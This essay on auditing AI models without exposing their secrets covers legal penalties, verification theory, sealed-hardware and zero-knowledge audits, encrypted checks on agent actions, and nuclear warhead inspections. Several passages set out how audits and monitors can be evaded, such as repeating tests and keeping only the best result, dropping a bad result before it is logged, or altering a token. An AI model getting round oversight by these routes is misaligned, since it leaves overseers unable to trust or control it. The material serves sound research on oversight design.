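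The European Union's maximum fine is much higher. Under the AI Act as amended in July 2026, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model, and can fine it if it doesn't comply.

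The penalty sections of the two state laws provide only for monetary penalties, so a developer caught lying may keep G. The condition then becomes F ≥ G/(qd), which in the example means a penalty of at least five times the gain. The table shows the largest gain for which each maximum penalty would deter lying if one lie in five came to light and the penalty were the only consequence. For the EU, it assumes that the developer also loses the gain.

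| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $600,000 |
| European Union | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 0.75% of annual turnover or €3.75 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size takes in $200,000 about every three and a half hours, and 0.75% of its annual turnover in a little under three days. If releasing a model a month early is worth a month's turnover, the European maximum would deter a lie only when the chance of exposure was at least 74%. On the same assumption, California's $1 million would not deter a lie even if the developer were certain to be caught, because it would still gain more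 than it paid.

California's legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's 2026 amendment cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The original maximums would have made little difference, since at the same odds a $10 million penalty deters a developer only from seeking gains of up to $2 million.

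However, several false answers might count as several violations, and neither state wrote its law to support a deployment licence. Both laws also exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects developers who make honest mistakes about models that are hard to measure, but it also means that proving an answer wrong is not enough to win a penalty. The effective value of d is therefore lower than the accuracy of the test.

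### Limited checks without fines

Economists have also studied what an overseer can achieve when it cannot impose fines and can only refuse approval. Sometimes the facts limit which lies a developer can tell. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont give each type of agent its own list of claims it can make.

Suppose a model has low, medium or high capability, and a developer can understate it by one level without being found out, but not by two. The overseer wants to deploy low and medium models. If the overseer accepts claims of either "low" or "medium", a developer with a high-capability model will claim "medium" and be allowed to deploy it. If the overseer accepts only "low", it makes the right decision every time, because a developer can pass off a medium model as low but not a high one.

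This works only because the developer of the medium model lies; the overseer would refuse it if it told the truth. Green and Laffont show that an overseer never needs a rule that relies on lying if, whenever type A can pass for type B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. That condition fails in the example. The overseer could announce a limit lower than the one it cares about, to allow for developers shading their answers, but that favours those who do.

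Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), consider a listener who can check only one fact. In their example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if the applicant's scores in two previous jobs average at least 50 out of 100, but has time to question only one of the former employers. The applicant knows both scores and wants the job either way. If all scores are equally likely, an employer who questions one former employer at random and hires on a score of 50 or more makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

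The best rule lets the applicant choose which employer to question and requires a score of about 67, which lowers the error rate to one in six. The applicant's choice shows which score is higher, but the required score has to rise because the applicant will always choose the higher one.

How much one check can achieve depends on the decision rule. If either of two filters would be enough, the developer can point to one that works and the overseer can check it. If both capability and security must pass, a single check cannot rule out mistakes. Suppose the overseer always approves a developer with no faults. Then it must also approve a developer whose only fault is in capability whenever it checks security, and one whose only fault is in security whenever it checks capability. The chances of these two mistakes add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove a general version of this bound,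 which also holds for an overseer that sometimes refuses a developer with no faults, provided the chance of that mistake is added to the sum.

With three facts and one check chosen at random, a developer with a single fault gets through two times in three.

### Checking only decisive claims

If checks are expensive but not strictly limited, the overseer can save them for claims that affect the outcome. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman study how to award a prize when several applicants want it. A government might face this problem when giving away a single place on a computing cluster. Under the best rule, the government names a favourite and a threshold in advance, then subtracts the cost of checking each applicant's claimed value from that value. If no applicant other than the favourite exceeds the threshold, the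 favourite gets the place unchecked. Otherwise the government checks only the applicant with the highest result, who gets the place if the claim is confirmed.

In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2020), Albin Erlanson and Andreas Kleiner study a decision more like the deployment decision. Someone must choose between a new policy and the status quo, using information held by people who may favour either. Under the best rule, each person either casts a plain vote or makes a specific claim that carries more weight, and the decision-maker checks every claim that is decisive.

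For example, let a plain yes count as +2 and a plain no as −2. Two parties say no, and a third supports deployment with a specific claim that counts as +7. The total is +3, so the model is deployed. A plain yes from the third party would have made the total −2, so the claim changed the outcome and the overseer must check it. If one of the other two had said yes, the total would have been positive with either the claim or a plain yes, and the overseer would not have needed to check the claim.

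None of these papers considers a deployment rule that requires a yes from every party, but the consequence is easy to work out. When all three parties say yes, each yes is decisive, because a no from any of them would have blocked deployment. Without penalties, an approval is therefore safe only if the overseer checks all three answers. This means the answers that need evidence are exactly those that contain no surplus disclosure.

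An answer of "no" rarely needs checking, because a party that wants the model deployed has no reason to invent a failure. The exception is a "no" from a party that gains if deployment is refused, such as a cloud host that trains a competing model.

The overseer should therefore collect the answers first and check them only if all of them are yes. If each party has a 90% chance of passing and answers honestly, this takes 2.19 checks on average. Checking each yes as it arrived would take 2.44, and the extra checks would all concern parties whose answers made no difference. Waiting saves only a little work, but it also prevents the overseer from opening evidence it doesn't need.

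Penalties still matter when checks are imperfect. If a check misses one lie in five and the overseer checks every claim, the developer still gains on average by lying unless the penalty is at least a quarter of the gain from an undetected lie. With heavier penalties, the overseer can return to checking a random sample.

Checking only decisive claims can fail badly if one company controls several answers. Suppose a rule requires at least eight of ten safeguards to work, and the developer claims that all ten do. No single claim is decisive, because nine working safeguards would also be enough, so the overseer would check nothing. Separate parties could also avoid checks by agreeing to lie together. The overseer can prevent this by having the developer name exactly eight safeguards, which makes every claim decisive, and checking those eight. Checking them without seeing the underlying data is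 a technical problem for sealed hardware and cryptography.

### When a developer says nothing

An overseer could instead wait for developers to volunteer evidence. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (writing about warranties and product quality) and Paul Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) each explained why someone with favourable evidence will reveal it and why silence should make others suspicious.

Suppose five developers have models that can solve 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 of the hundred dangerous tasks. Each can prove its score or stay silent, but cannot forge a result, and each wants outsiders to believe that its score is low. If all five stay silent, outsiders will assume the average, 50, so the developers that scored 10 and 30 gain by proving their scores. The average of the remaining three is then 70, so the developer that scored 50 also proves its score. The average of the last two is 80,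 so the developer that scored 70 does the same. Only the developer that scored 90 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score from that.

For a yes-or-no decision, the overseer can count silence as a no. A developer below the limit will then prove that it is, and nothing the others could disclose would help them. This burden of proof gives developers a reason to produce evidence, and it also protects privacy after a refusal.

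The argument depends on outsiders knowing that the developer has the evidence. A developer that never ran the test has no result to disclose, and if the overseer excuses that, a developer that expects a bad result will avoid testing. The overseer must therefore count "not tested" as a no too. A developer with a safe model may also withhold a detailed report because it would help attackers or rivals, which makes silence weaker evidence of a problem. The overseer should make the required proof as narrow as possible before drawing a conclusion from its absence.

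Existing laws make a developer's silence more visible and sometimes punish it. A developer that redacts a document published under SB 53 must describe the kind of redaction and justify it, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could check it later. In the EU, a provider faces the same maximum fine for ignoring the Commission's request for information as for giving a misleading reply. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and specify the information it wants, a requirement that would suit a minimal audit.

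Voluntary disclosure could also undo some of the privacy that a minimal audit provides. Suppose an overseer asks only whether the score is below 60, and two developers with scores of 10 and 50 both pass. If the developer that scored 10 publishes its score to attract customers, customers will ask why the other hasn't. An overseer could prevent this only by forbidding developers to publish good safety results, which would be hard to defend.

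### Whether the overseer keeps to the rule

The overseer may have its own reasons to cheat. An auditor may want to please the developer that pays it, while an official may prefer to refuse deployment because nobody can blame them for an accident with a model that was never deployed.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li study the same problem for auctioneers in *Credible Auctions* (2020). They call a protocol *credible* if the auctioneer never gains by breaking the rules in a way that no participant could detect alone. A sealed-bid second-price auction isn't credible. If the bids are 9, 6 and 4, the seller can tell the winner that somebody bid 8 and collect 8 instead of 6. The winner can't tell that this is false, and the losers see only that they lost. In a first-price auction, the winner owes its own bid, so it knows the correct price without relying on the seller.

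A mechanism can be credible without being private. Haupt and Hitzig note that the ascending second-price auction is credible but not contextually private, while the descending first-price auction is both.

Suppose the overseer questions the developer, the host and the provider in private, under the rule that all must pass. If it approves the model although the host said no, the host knows that the overseer broke the rule. If it refuses although all three said yes, each party can suppose that one of the others failed, and they could discover the truth only by comparing their answers. Aram Grigoryan and Markus Möller measure how *auditable* a rule is by how many participants must pool their information to detect that something went wrong. In this example, that number is one for a wrongful approval and three for a wrongful refusal.

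If a refusal must name the party that failed, the second number falls to one, because a host that said yes will know that any blame placed on it is false. The overseer must name the same party to everyone. Otherwise, it could privately tell the developer that the host failed, the host that the provider failed, and the provider that the developer failed. The naming requirement also lets the sequential protocol pass the privacy test, so in this case it helps with both accountability and formal privacy.

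Detecting fraud is less useful for approvals, because the party that can detect it may not want to report it. A host that admitted a failure and then hears "deploy" may welcome the business. The public, which bears the risk, hears only that the audit succeeded. This is especially concerning when developers hire their own auditors, as the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to do.

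A second overseer could recheck a random sample of the first overseer's approvals. The deterrence formula then applies to the first overseer, with G as its gain from a false approval. For an outside auditor, that gain might be a renewed contract, which is probably worth far less than the developer's gain from releasing a model. A smaller penalty could therefore be enough to deter the auditor.

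## Proving facts about a hidden model with sealed hardware and cryptography

Sealed hardware or a cryptographic proof lets an overseer check a developer's answer without seeing the evidence behind it. Repeating randomly chosen parts of a long calculation needs fewer resources, but the auditor currently sees those parts in full.

### Running the test inside sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a statement of what software it has loaded, using a secret key that is meant never to leave the chip.

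Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit for a developer that won't share its weights and an auditor that won't share its test:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a public key and a matching secret key. It signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the image.
2. The developer checks this statement, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
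3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and calculates a single overall result.
4. It signs a second statement, which ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test, publishes it in a public log, and shuts down.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them. The prototype publishes a score, but the marking code could instead report only whether the model solved fewer than 60 of the 100 dangerous tasks.

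A yes-or-no result also protects the developer against a dishonest auditor, who might write marking code that leaks the model's weights disguised as a result. A yes or no can carry at most one bit and a score from 0 to 100 at most 6.7 bits, while the weights of the model in the prototype take up about 32 billion bits.

That model was Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per parameter. Schnabl and colleagues ran it in Amazon's Nitro enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic chat. The enclave used ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). They put the cost at 2.2 times that of the same processors without an enclave and 21.7 times that of the GPU. The 21.7 figure is too low because it leaves out the cost of the enclave. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost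 $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much in the enclave.

Even so, an audit would cost little, since a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to $5.80 and take 15 hours. Memory was the bigger obstacle because a leading model would not fit. Newer hardware has eased the limits on both speed and memory. Enclaves on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs slow the work by no more than 7%, according to *Conditional Recall* (2025). In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described enclaves as better suited to limited checks on one GPU than to certifying a whole training run, because they could not span several GPUs. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes enclaves that span several GPUs on Blackwell systems, with encrypted links between the chips.

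Schnabl and colleagues designed the audit to withstand attackers who tamper with network traffic, and attackers who control the machine and can copy its memory or restore it to an earlier state. The design does not stop anyone from blocking the audit. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have broken enclaves before. *Conditional Recall* lists attacks that exploit timing, speculative execution and patterns of memory access. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it claims for its H100 chip, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze. This exclusion matters whether the developer or the auditor keeps the machine. The developer has the most to gain from a false result and would have unlimited physical access, while leaving the machine with the auditor would put the developer's weights at risk.

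A hardware weakness can let an attacker read the enclave's memory and steal the weights or the test questions. It can also let an attacker extract the signing key and forge results for tests that never ran. An overseer can recover from forgery by rejecting statements from the affected hardware or software and repeating the audits, but cannot undo the theft of the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different makers, noting that this makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. Suppose each of two enclaves has an independent 10% chance of being broken. Requiring both signatures cuts the risk of a forged result from 10% to 1%, but using two enclaves raises the risk of a leak from 10% to 19%.

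### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A *commitment* is the digital version of a sealed envelope. The developer publishes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the weights combined with a secret random number. The developer can't switch models later, because nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights either. The random number matters most when the hidden value is easy to guess. If a developer committed to a whole-number score from 0 to 100 without a random number, anyone could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which matched.

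A *zero-knowledge proof* then lets the developer show that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else about them. It may seem odd that anyone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and a trick that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how a short check can be enough. Suppose a developer claims that

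(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon starts a new row. The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to merge the columns of the second table. This gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Multiplying the first table by this single column gives 239 and 543. Merging the columns of the claimed answer in the same way gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553.

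For large tables, this check takes far less work than a full multiplication, and a wrong answer rarely passes if the random numbers come from a large range. Modern proof systems apply related checks to committed tables, so the auditor sees a few random combinations of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves. A zero-knowledge proof masks those combinations too.

ZKAudit (Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to audit models without revealing the models or their training data. It took 328 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 3.5 million parameters, according to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take almost four days.

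Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving only how the finished model performs. The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range. The auditor chooses the test only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a 512-token test, they estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. A 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds. These figures are sums of separately timed operations on made-up numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

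In this scheme, the auditor learns the model's design and exact test result, although a proof that the result lies within the range would be enough for a decision. The developer learns the test questions, so the auditor needs a new test for every audit. With an enclave, an auditor can keep a good test secret and reuse it.

### Proving what a model wrote

Liang and colleagues' standard measure is how well a model predicts a given text. But to find out whether a model can break into a computer, an overseer has to let it write long answers, and then needs proof that the committed model wrote them. Such proofs have become much faster to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that an earlier system, ZKML, takes 67 minutes on a model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 93 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters, although on different hardware. It also describes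 FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a still larger model. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work by proving only part of the calculation.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 5 of the 163 parts of the calculation | 21 minutes | 4.3 MiB | No |
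| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | A prompt and reply of 4,096 tokens in total | 93 seconds | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | By default, the one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | Yes |

Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents per proof, so a hundred answers of this length would cost $6.40 and take under three hours. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, and Anthropic has a computer-checked proof that its protocol is sound. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser standard than the default.

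In Lim and Yong's scheme, the developer commits to the intermediate results of all 163 parts, then proves the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 parts in between is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. The deterrence formula for a developer that loses its gain when caught then requires a penalty of at least 53 times the gain. The random choice must also come from an outside source, after the developer has committed. If the software derives it from the commitments, the developer can change them slightly and try again in private until the sample misses the false part, which at these odds would take barely more than one attempt on average.

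People who rely on proofs like these don't have to trust a chipmaker, but they must trust that the equations describe the intended model. Some systems, including Lim and Yong's, also depend on starting parameters whose creator may be able to forge proofs.

All three systems in the table prove statements about an integer copy of the model, because the usual arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. Solberg's copy picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time. In *FlashProve-Next*, an independent project despite its name, Song (2026) objects that customers don't use the copy. When the copy and the real model disagree, an honest provider may also be unable to produce a proof, and that failure reveals something about the hidden calculation.

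Song instead proposes committing to the weights as the company runs them and checking random samples of the real calculation, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation or of the tokens wrong and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth means each proof takes about 6.6 times the resources.

That tolerance may be acceptable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model. But a developer that wants its model to look harmless could run the full model and then alter one token, which may be enough to spoil a working attack. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee, so this method isn't suitable for proving that a model failed a dangerous task.

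### Replaying parts of a training run

An overseer may also want to know how a developer trained a model, for instance whether it carried out the safety training it promised. Proving every training step is slow, so *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeats a random selection of them. In its setting, a client pays a provider to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on the client's data.

For each training step, the provider records the model's error, the size of the change to its weights, and fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. It commits to every record and regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the training state. Once the provider has sealed all the records, the auditor picks steps at random. For each one, the auditor loads the preceding checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the record. They must match to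 the last bit. Exact matching requires the same hardware and software, and it slowed the training of models with 7 billion parameters by 13% to 50%. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps, and all of them matched exactly.

A trial run of 100 steps contained three planted deviations: a false error figure at step 19, a false report of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth was step 35, where the provider had reported no change to the weights but the replay showed one. Separate targeted checks of steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two deviations. The random audit took 145 seconds, about 40% as long as the training, because reaching a chosen step means repeating the steps before it.

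A single trial can't give a detection rate, but the odds of drawing a bad step are easy to calculate. If the auditor draws 10 of 200 steps, the chance of drawing at least one bad step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. The chance of catching one is higher, because the replay also covers the steps between each checkpoint and the chosen step. Xia and colleagues calculate that if five updates were skipped, the replay would cover at least one of them 55% of the time.

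They tried to improve the odds by drawing mostly from the steps with the most unusual reported figures. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate (which controls how much each step changes the weights) at five steps, the chance of drawing one of them rose from 23% to 64% in each of three runs. When the provider had skipped five updates, the chances were 5%, 30% and 5%, so a plain random draw would have worked better in two of the three runs. A provider that knows the method can also report unremarkable figures for the steps it falsifies, so the plain draw seems safer against deliberate cheating.

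The auditor in this scheme sees checkpoints, batches of training data and every reported figure. A client may not mind, since much of the data is its own, but a developer under audit would reveal much of what a minimal audit is meant to protect. Xia and colleagues describe what a private version would have to prove but have not built one. They cite another system, VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning in zero knowledge. At that rate, a hundred steps would take roughly three to seven hours.

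An enclave could hide the evidence more efficiently. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a fast but untrusted GPU does most of the training on private data, and an enclave on an ordinary processor recalculates random parts of that work. An overseer that trusted the hardware could then accept the enclave's signed verdict without seeing the data.

### Auditing an agent's actions without reading them

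Some checks have to happen after deployment. An AI agent that can send email or change files may try to do something its user never authorised. An outside auditor could examine each action before it takes effect, but would normally have to read the user's instructions, the proposed action and what happened before it.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A trusted program on the user's side, the controller, turns the instructions, action and history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditor's server compares this list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

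In a typical setup, the encrypted comparison took 0.18 seconds, and the whole check took about 0.66 seconds without network delays. Encryption changed none of the 760 decisions that Luo and colleagues compared. On 1,252 recorded actions, the system caught 82% of the unsafe ones and blocked 15% of the safe ones at one setting. A simple statistical classifier with the same inputs caught 94% and blocked 11%, and was also faster under encryption. In 80 invented scenarios that varied what the user had authorised, the system never judged all four versions of a scenario correctly.

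The privacy protection covers only the auditor's side. The controller sees the instructions, the action, the history and every similarity score unencrypted, and it holds the decryption key. It could reconstruct the auditor's examples by sending carefully chosen queries. The auditor still sees the timing and size of requests, and may learn more from what the agent does next. The user must also trust the server to calculate honestly, because it could return a false score that looks valid.

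This arrangement suits a user who wants protection but not an overseer who has to enforce a rule, because the auditor never learns the verdict and whoever runs the controller decides whether to follow it. If the developer runs the controller, the overseer would need separate evidence that the verdict is being followed, which it could get, for instance, by requiring the controller to run in an enclave.

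### Which model, and what else was there?

A verified result shows only that an agreed test or procedure gave that result on a particular model. The test may still be a poor measure of danger. Liang and colleagues write that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety". A replay has the same weakness, because the audit passes if the provider follows the agreed plan exactly, even if the agreed training data happens to be harmful.

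The company may also deploy a different model from the one audited. As Lim and Yong put it, "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name". In the last part of Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model that serves customers also runs in an enclave, which signs each reply together with the model's fingerprint and audit result. A customer can compare these with the public log. The instructions and software around a model also affect what it does, so their versions need checking too. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft Azure service publishes which versions of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) it has approved.

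Schnabl and colleagues would also let a developer test a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from that model. This is risky when the audit checks a capability limit, because the copy may score lower than the full model. In their trial, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the uncompressed one on the GPU answered 59%. If the limit had been 55%, the copy would have passed even though the full model exceeded the limit. The overseer should test the version that the company will deploy, or set the limit low enough to allow for the difference.

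A valid proof also doesn't show that the developer reported every attempt. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that is over the limit may sometimes pass by luck. If it has a 10% chance of passing each audit, a developer that can repeat the audit ten times and publish only the best result has a 65% chance of getting a pass. A public log prevents this only if it also records failed attempts. A developer that controls the machine could disconnect it before it sends a bad result, so the log should record the start of each audit, and a missing result should count as a no, like any other failure to answer. Lim and Yong recommend similar rules for their proofs, including tying every retry to the original request and recording missed deadlines.

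A model that the developer never submits is harder to detect. An enclave can report only on what somebody loads into it, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that even a GPU in its confidential mode doesn't guarantee a full account of how its resources were used. The paper suggests giving chips computational puzzles and timing their answers, since a chip busy with other work may respond late. This might reveal undeclared work, but only on chips the overseer knows about.

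## Yes-or-no inspections of nuclear warheads

Since the 1990s, arms-control researchers have worked on an inspection that ends in a single yes or no. A country presents a sealed container and declares that it contains a nuclear warhead. An inspector has to find out whether this is true without learning how the warhead is built.

Past agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed long-range weapons, which inspectors could count by looking at silos, submarines and bombers. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would have to check the warheads themselves, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012).

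### Sealed detectors with a red or green light

The obvious way to check a warhead is to measure its radiation, but the measurement reveals too much. The gamma rays from plutonium show which isotopes it contains, and a neutron image shows the shape of the parts. Owners keep these facts secret for their own security. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also obliges them not to help other countries build nuclear weapons, so they can't show the data even to an inspector they trust.

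An *information barrier* is a sealed instrument that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light. It does for a physical object roughly what an enclave does for a model. The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the instrument leaks no other information, and the inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement. The host usually keeps the instrument between inspections and could tamper with it.

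An *attribute* inspection checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A *template* inspection compares it with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Attributes are easier to agree on because nobody has to supply a reference warhead, but the host knows the thresholds and can cheat without falling below them. If the minimum were 2 kg and a warhead contained 4 kg, the host could remove almost half the plutonium and still get a green light. A template inspection would detect the removal, provided the reference warhead is genuine.

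### The Trilateral Initiative

The largest attempt at attribute inspection was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted the agency to be able to monitor plutonium from weapons indefinitely, as Shea recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative*. They settled on three attributes: plutonium is present, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (a sign that it is suitable for weapons), and its mass exceeds a threshold.

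*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the instrument. Its computers have no hard drives and keep secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone breaks in during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power. The instrument also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the data from unclassified samples. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so it can't use that signal to give correct results in tests but false ones in inspections.

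American laboratories built two prototypes, and both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. The engineers had no diagnostic information in that mode and spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes through a one-way link, which would help with repairs but give the inspector one more thing to take on trust.

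The initiative ended before the agency could use the method, but a Russian laboratory in Sarov finished an instrument and demonstrated it in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed the tests by telephone and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video.

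Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lights were correct every time. The tests were fairly easy, though. Only one plutonium measurement took place in secure mode. The laboratory had made four plutonium sources, but the account of the three days mentions measurements of only three. The fourth had a mass of 2 kg and an isotope ratio of 0.10, which put it on both thresholds, where a yes-or-no answer is most likely to be wrong.

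The instrument had a separate light for each attribute, so a 1 kg source of weapons-grade plutonium would fail on mass but turn the other two lights green. If the inspector needs only the overall verdict, those two lights reveal more than necessary, and a single combined light would avoid this.

### The British and Norwegian exercises

The United Kingdom and Norway began developing such inspections together in 2007, the first joint attempt by a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They designed a portable information barrier made of standard electronic parts. Before use, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could then take the original apart. After use, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the data.

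In June 2009, Norway and Britain rehearsed the dismantling of a nuclear bomb, with their real roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", which owned the bomb, and Britain played the inspecting country, "Luvania". A piece of radioactive cobalt took the place of the plutonium. The information barrier gave a green light all four times it was used, and the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object from start to finish. But they couldn't confirm that it had ever been a bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) call this the "initialisation problem" and leave it unsolved.

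Many of the problems were practical. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised. The host also had to consider what its answers would reveal in combination. The two governments suggest that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them, which would be difficult in a protocol where each question depends on the previous answer.

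A second exercise, in December 2010, showed what happens when the host discloses too little. This time Britain hosted, at a real nuclear weapons site, and its team had instructions to put security first. The Norwegian inspectors got no building plans and no details of how the container was made. They couldn't work out how someone might smuggle material out or fool the detector, so they left without an inspection strategy.

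The partners later tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, improved its analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. It could detect whether plutonium was weapons-grade, but Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes it as a research tool. The paper concludes that countries will have to exchange a great deal of background information before an inspector can learn much from the barrier's light. It does not recommend sharing "any information superfluous to the aims of the declaration being verified", which is close to the principle behind contextual privacy. In practice, the necessary information included how a building works and what its owners mean by particular words.

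### Matching two objects without measuring either

An information barrier records the secret and then hides it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without ever recording the secret.

They explain the idea with marbles. Suppose a host has two bags of 30 marbles each and wants to prove that the bags hold the same number without revealing that number. The host secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which bag to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. Since both sides had agreed on 100 beforehand, the inspector learns only that the bags match.

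If the bags held 30 and 25, the host could prepare buckets of 70 and 75. But half the time the inspector would pair them the other way and count 95 and 105. This would reveal both the cheating and the difference between the bags, so the host's secrets are safe only if the host is honest.

For warheads, the marbles become neutrons. The buckets are *bubble detectors*, tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that are ready to boil. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a bubble, which stays visible, so the detector needs no electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston set out the procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013). In outline:

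1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile. Both it and the warhead under inspection go into sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles that a detector would collect with nothing in the beam, say 1,000.
3. The inspector announces how to turn the containers and where to put the detectors.
4. The host, which knows the design, works out how many bubbles each detector will collect behind a genuine warhead. Where it expects 300, it preloads 700 in private and covers the detector.
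5. The host offers two such sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use with which warhead.
6. A neutron beam passes through each warhead, and the inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,000.

Random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 300 or so would vary, and an inspector could estimate that number from the scatter of repeated measurements. The host therefore creates the preload by exposing the detectors to neutrons too. The preload then has a variance of 700, and the total of about 1,000 has a variance of 1,000 however it divides between preload and measurement.

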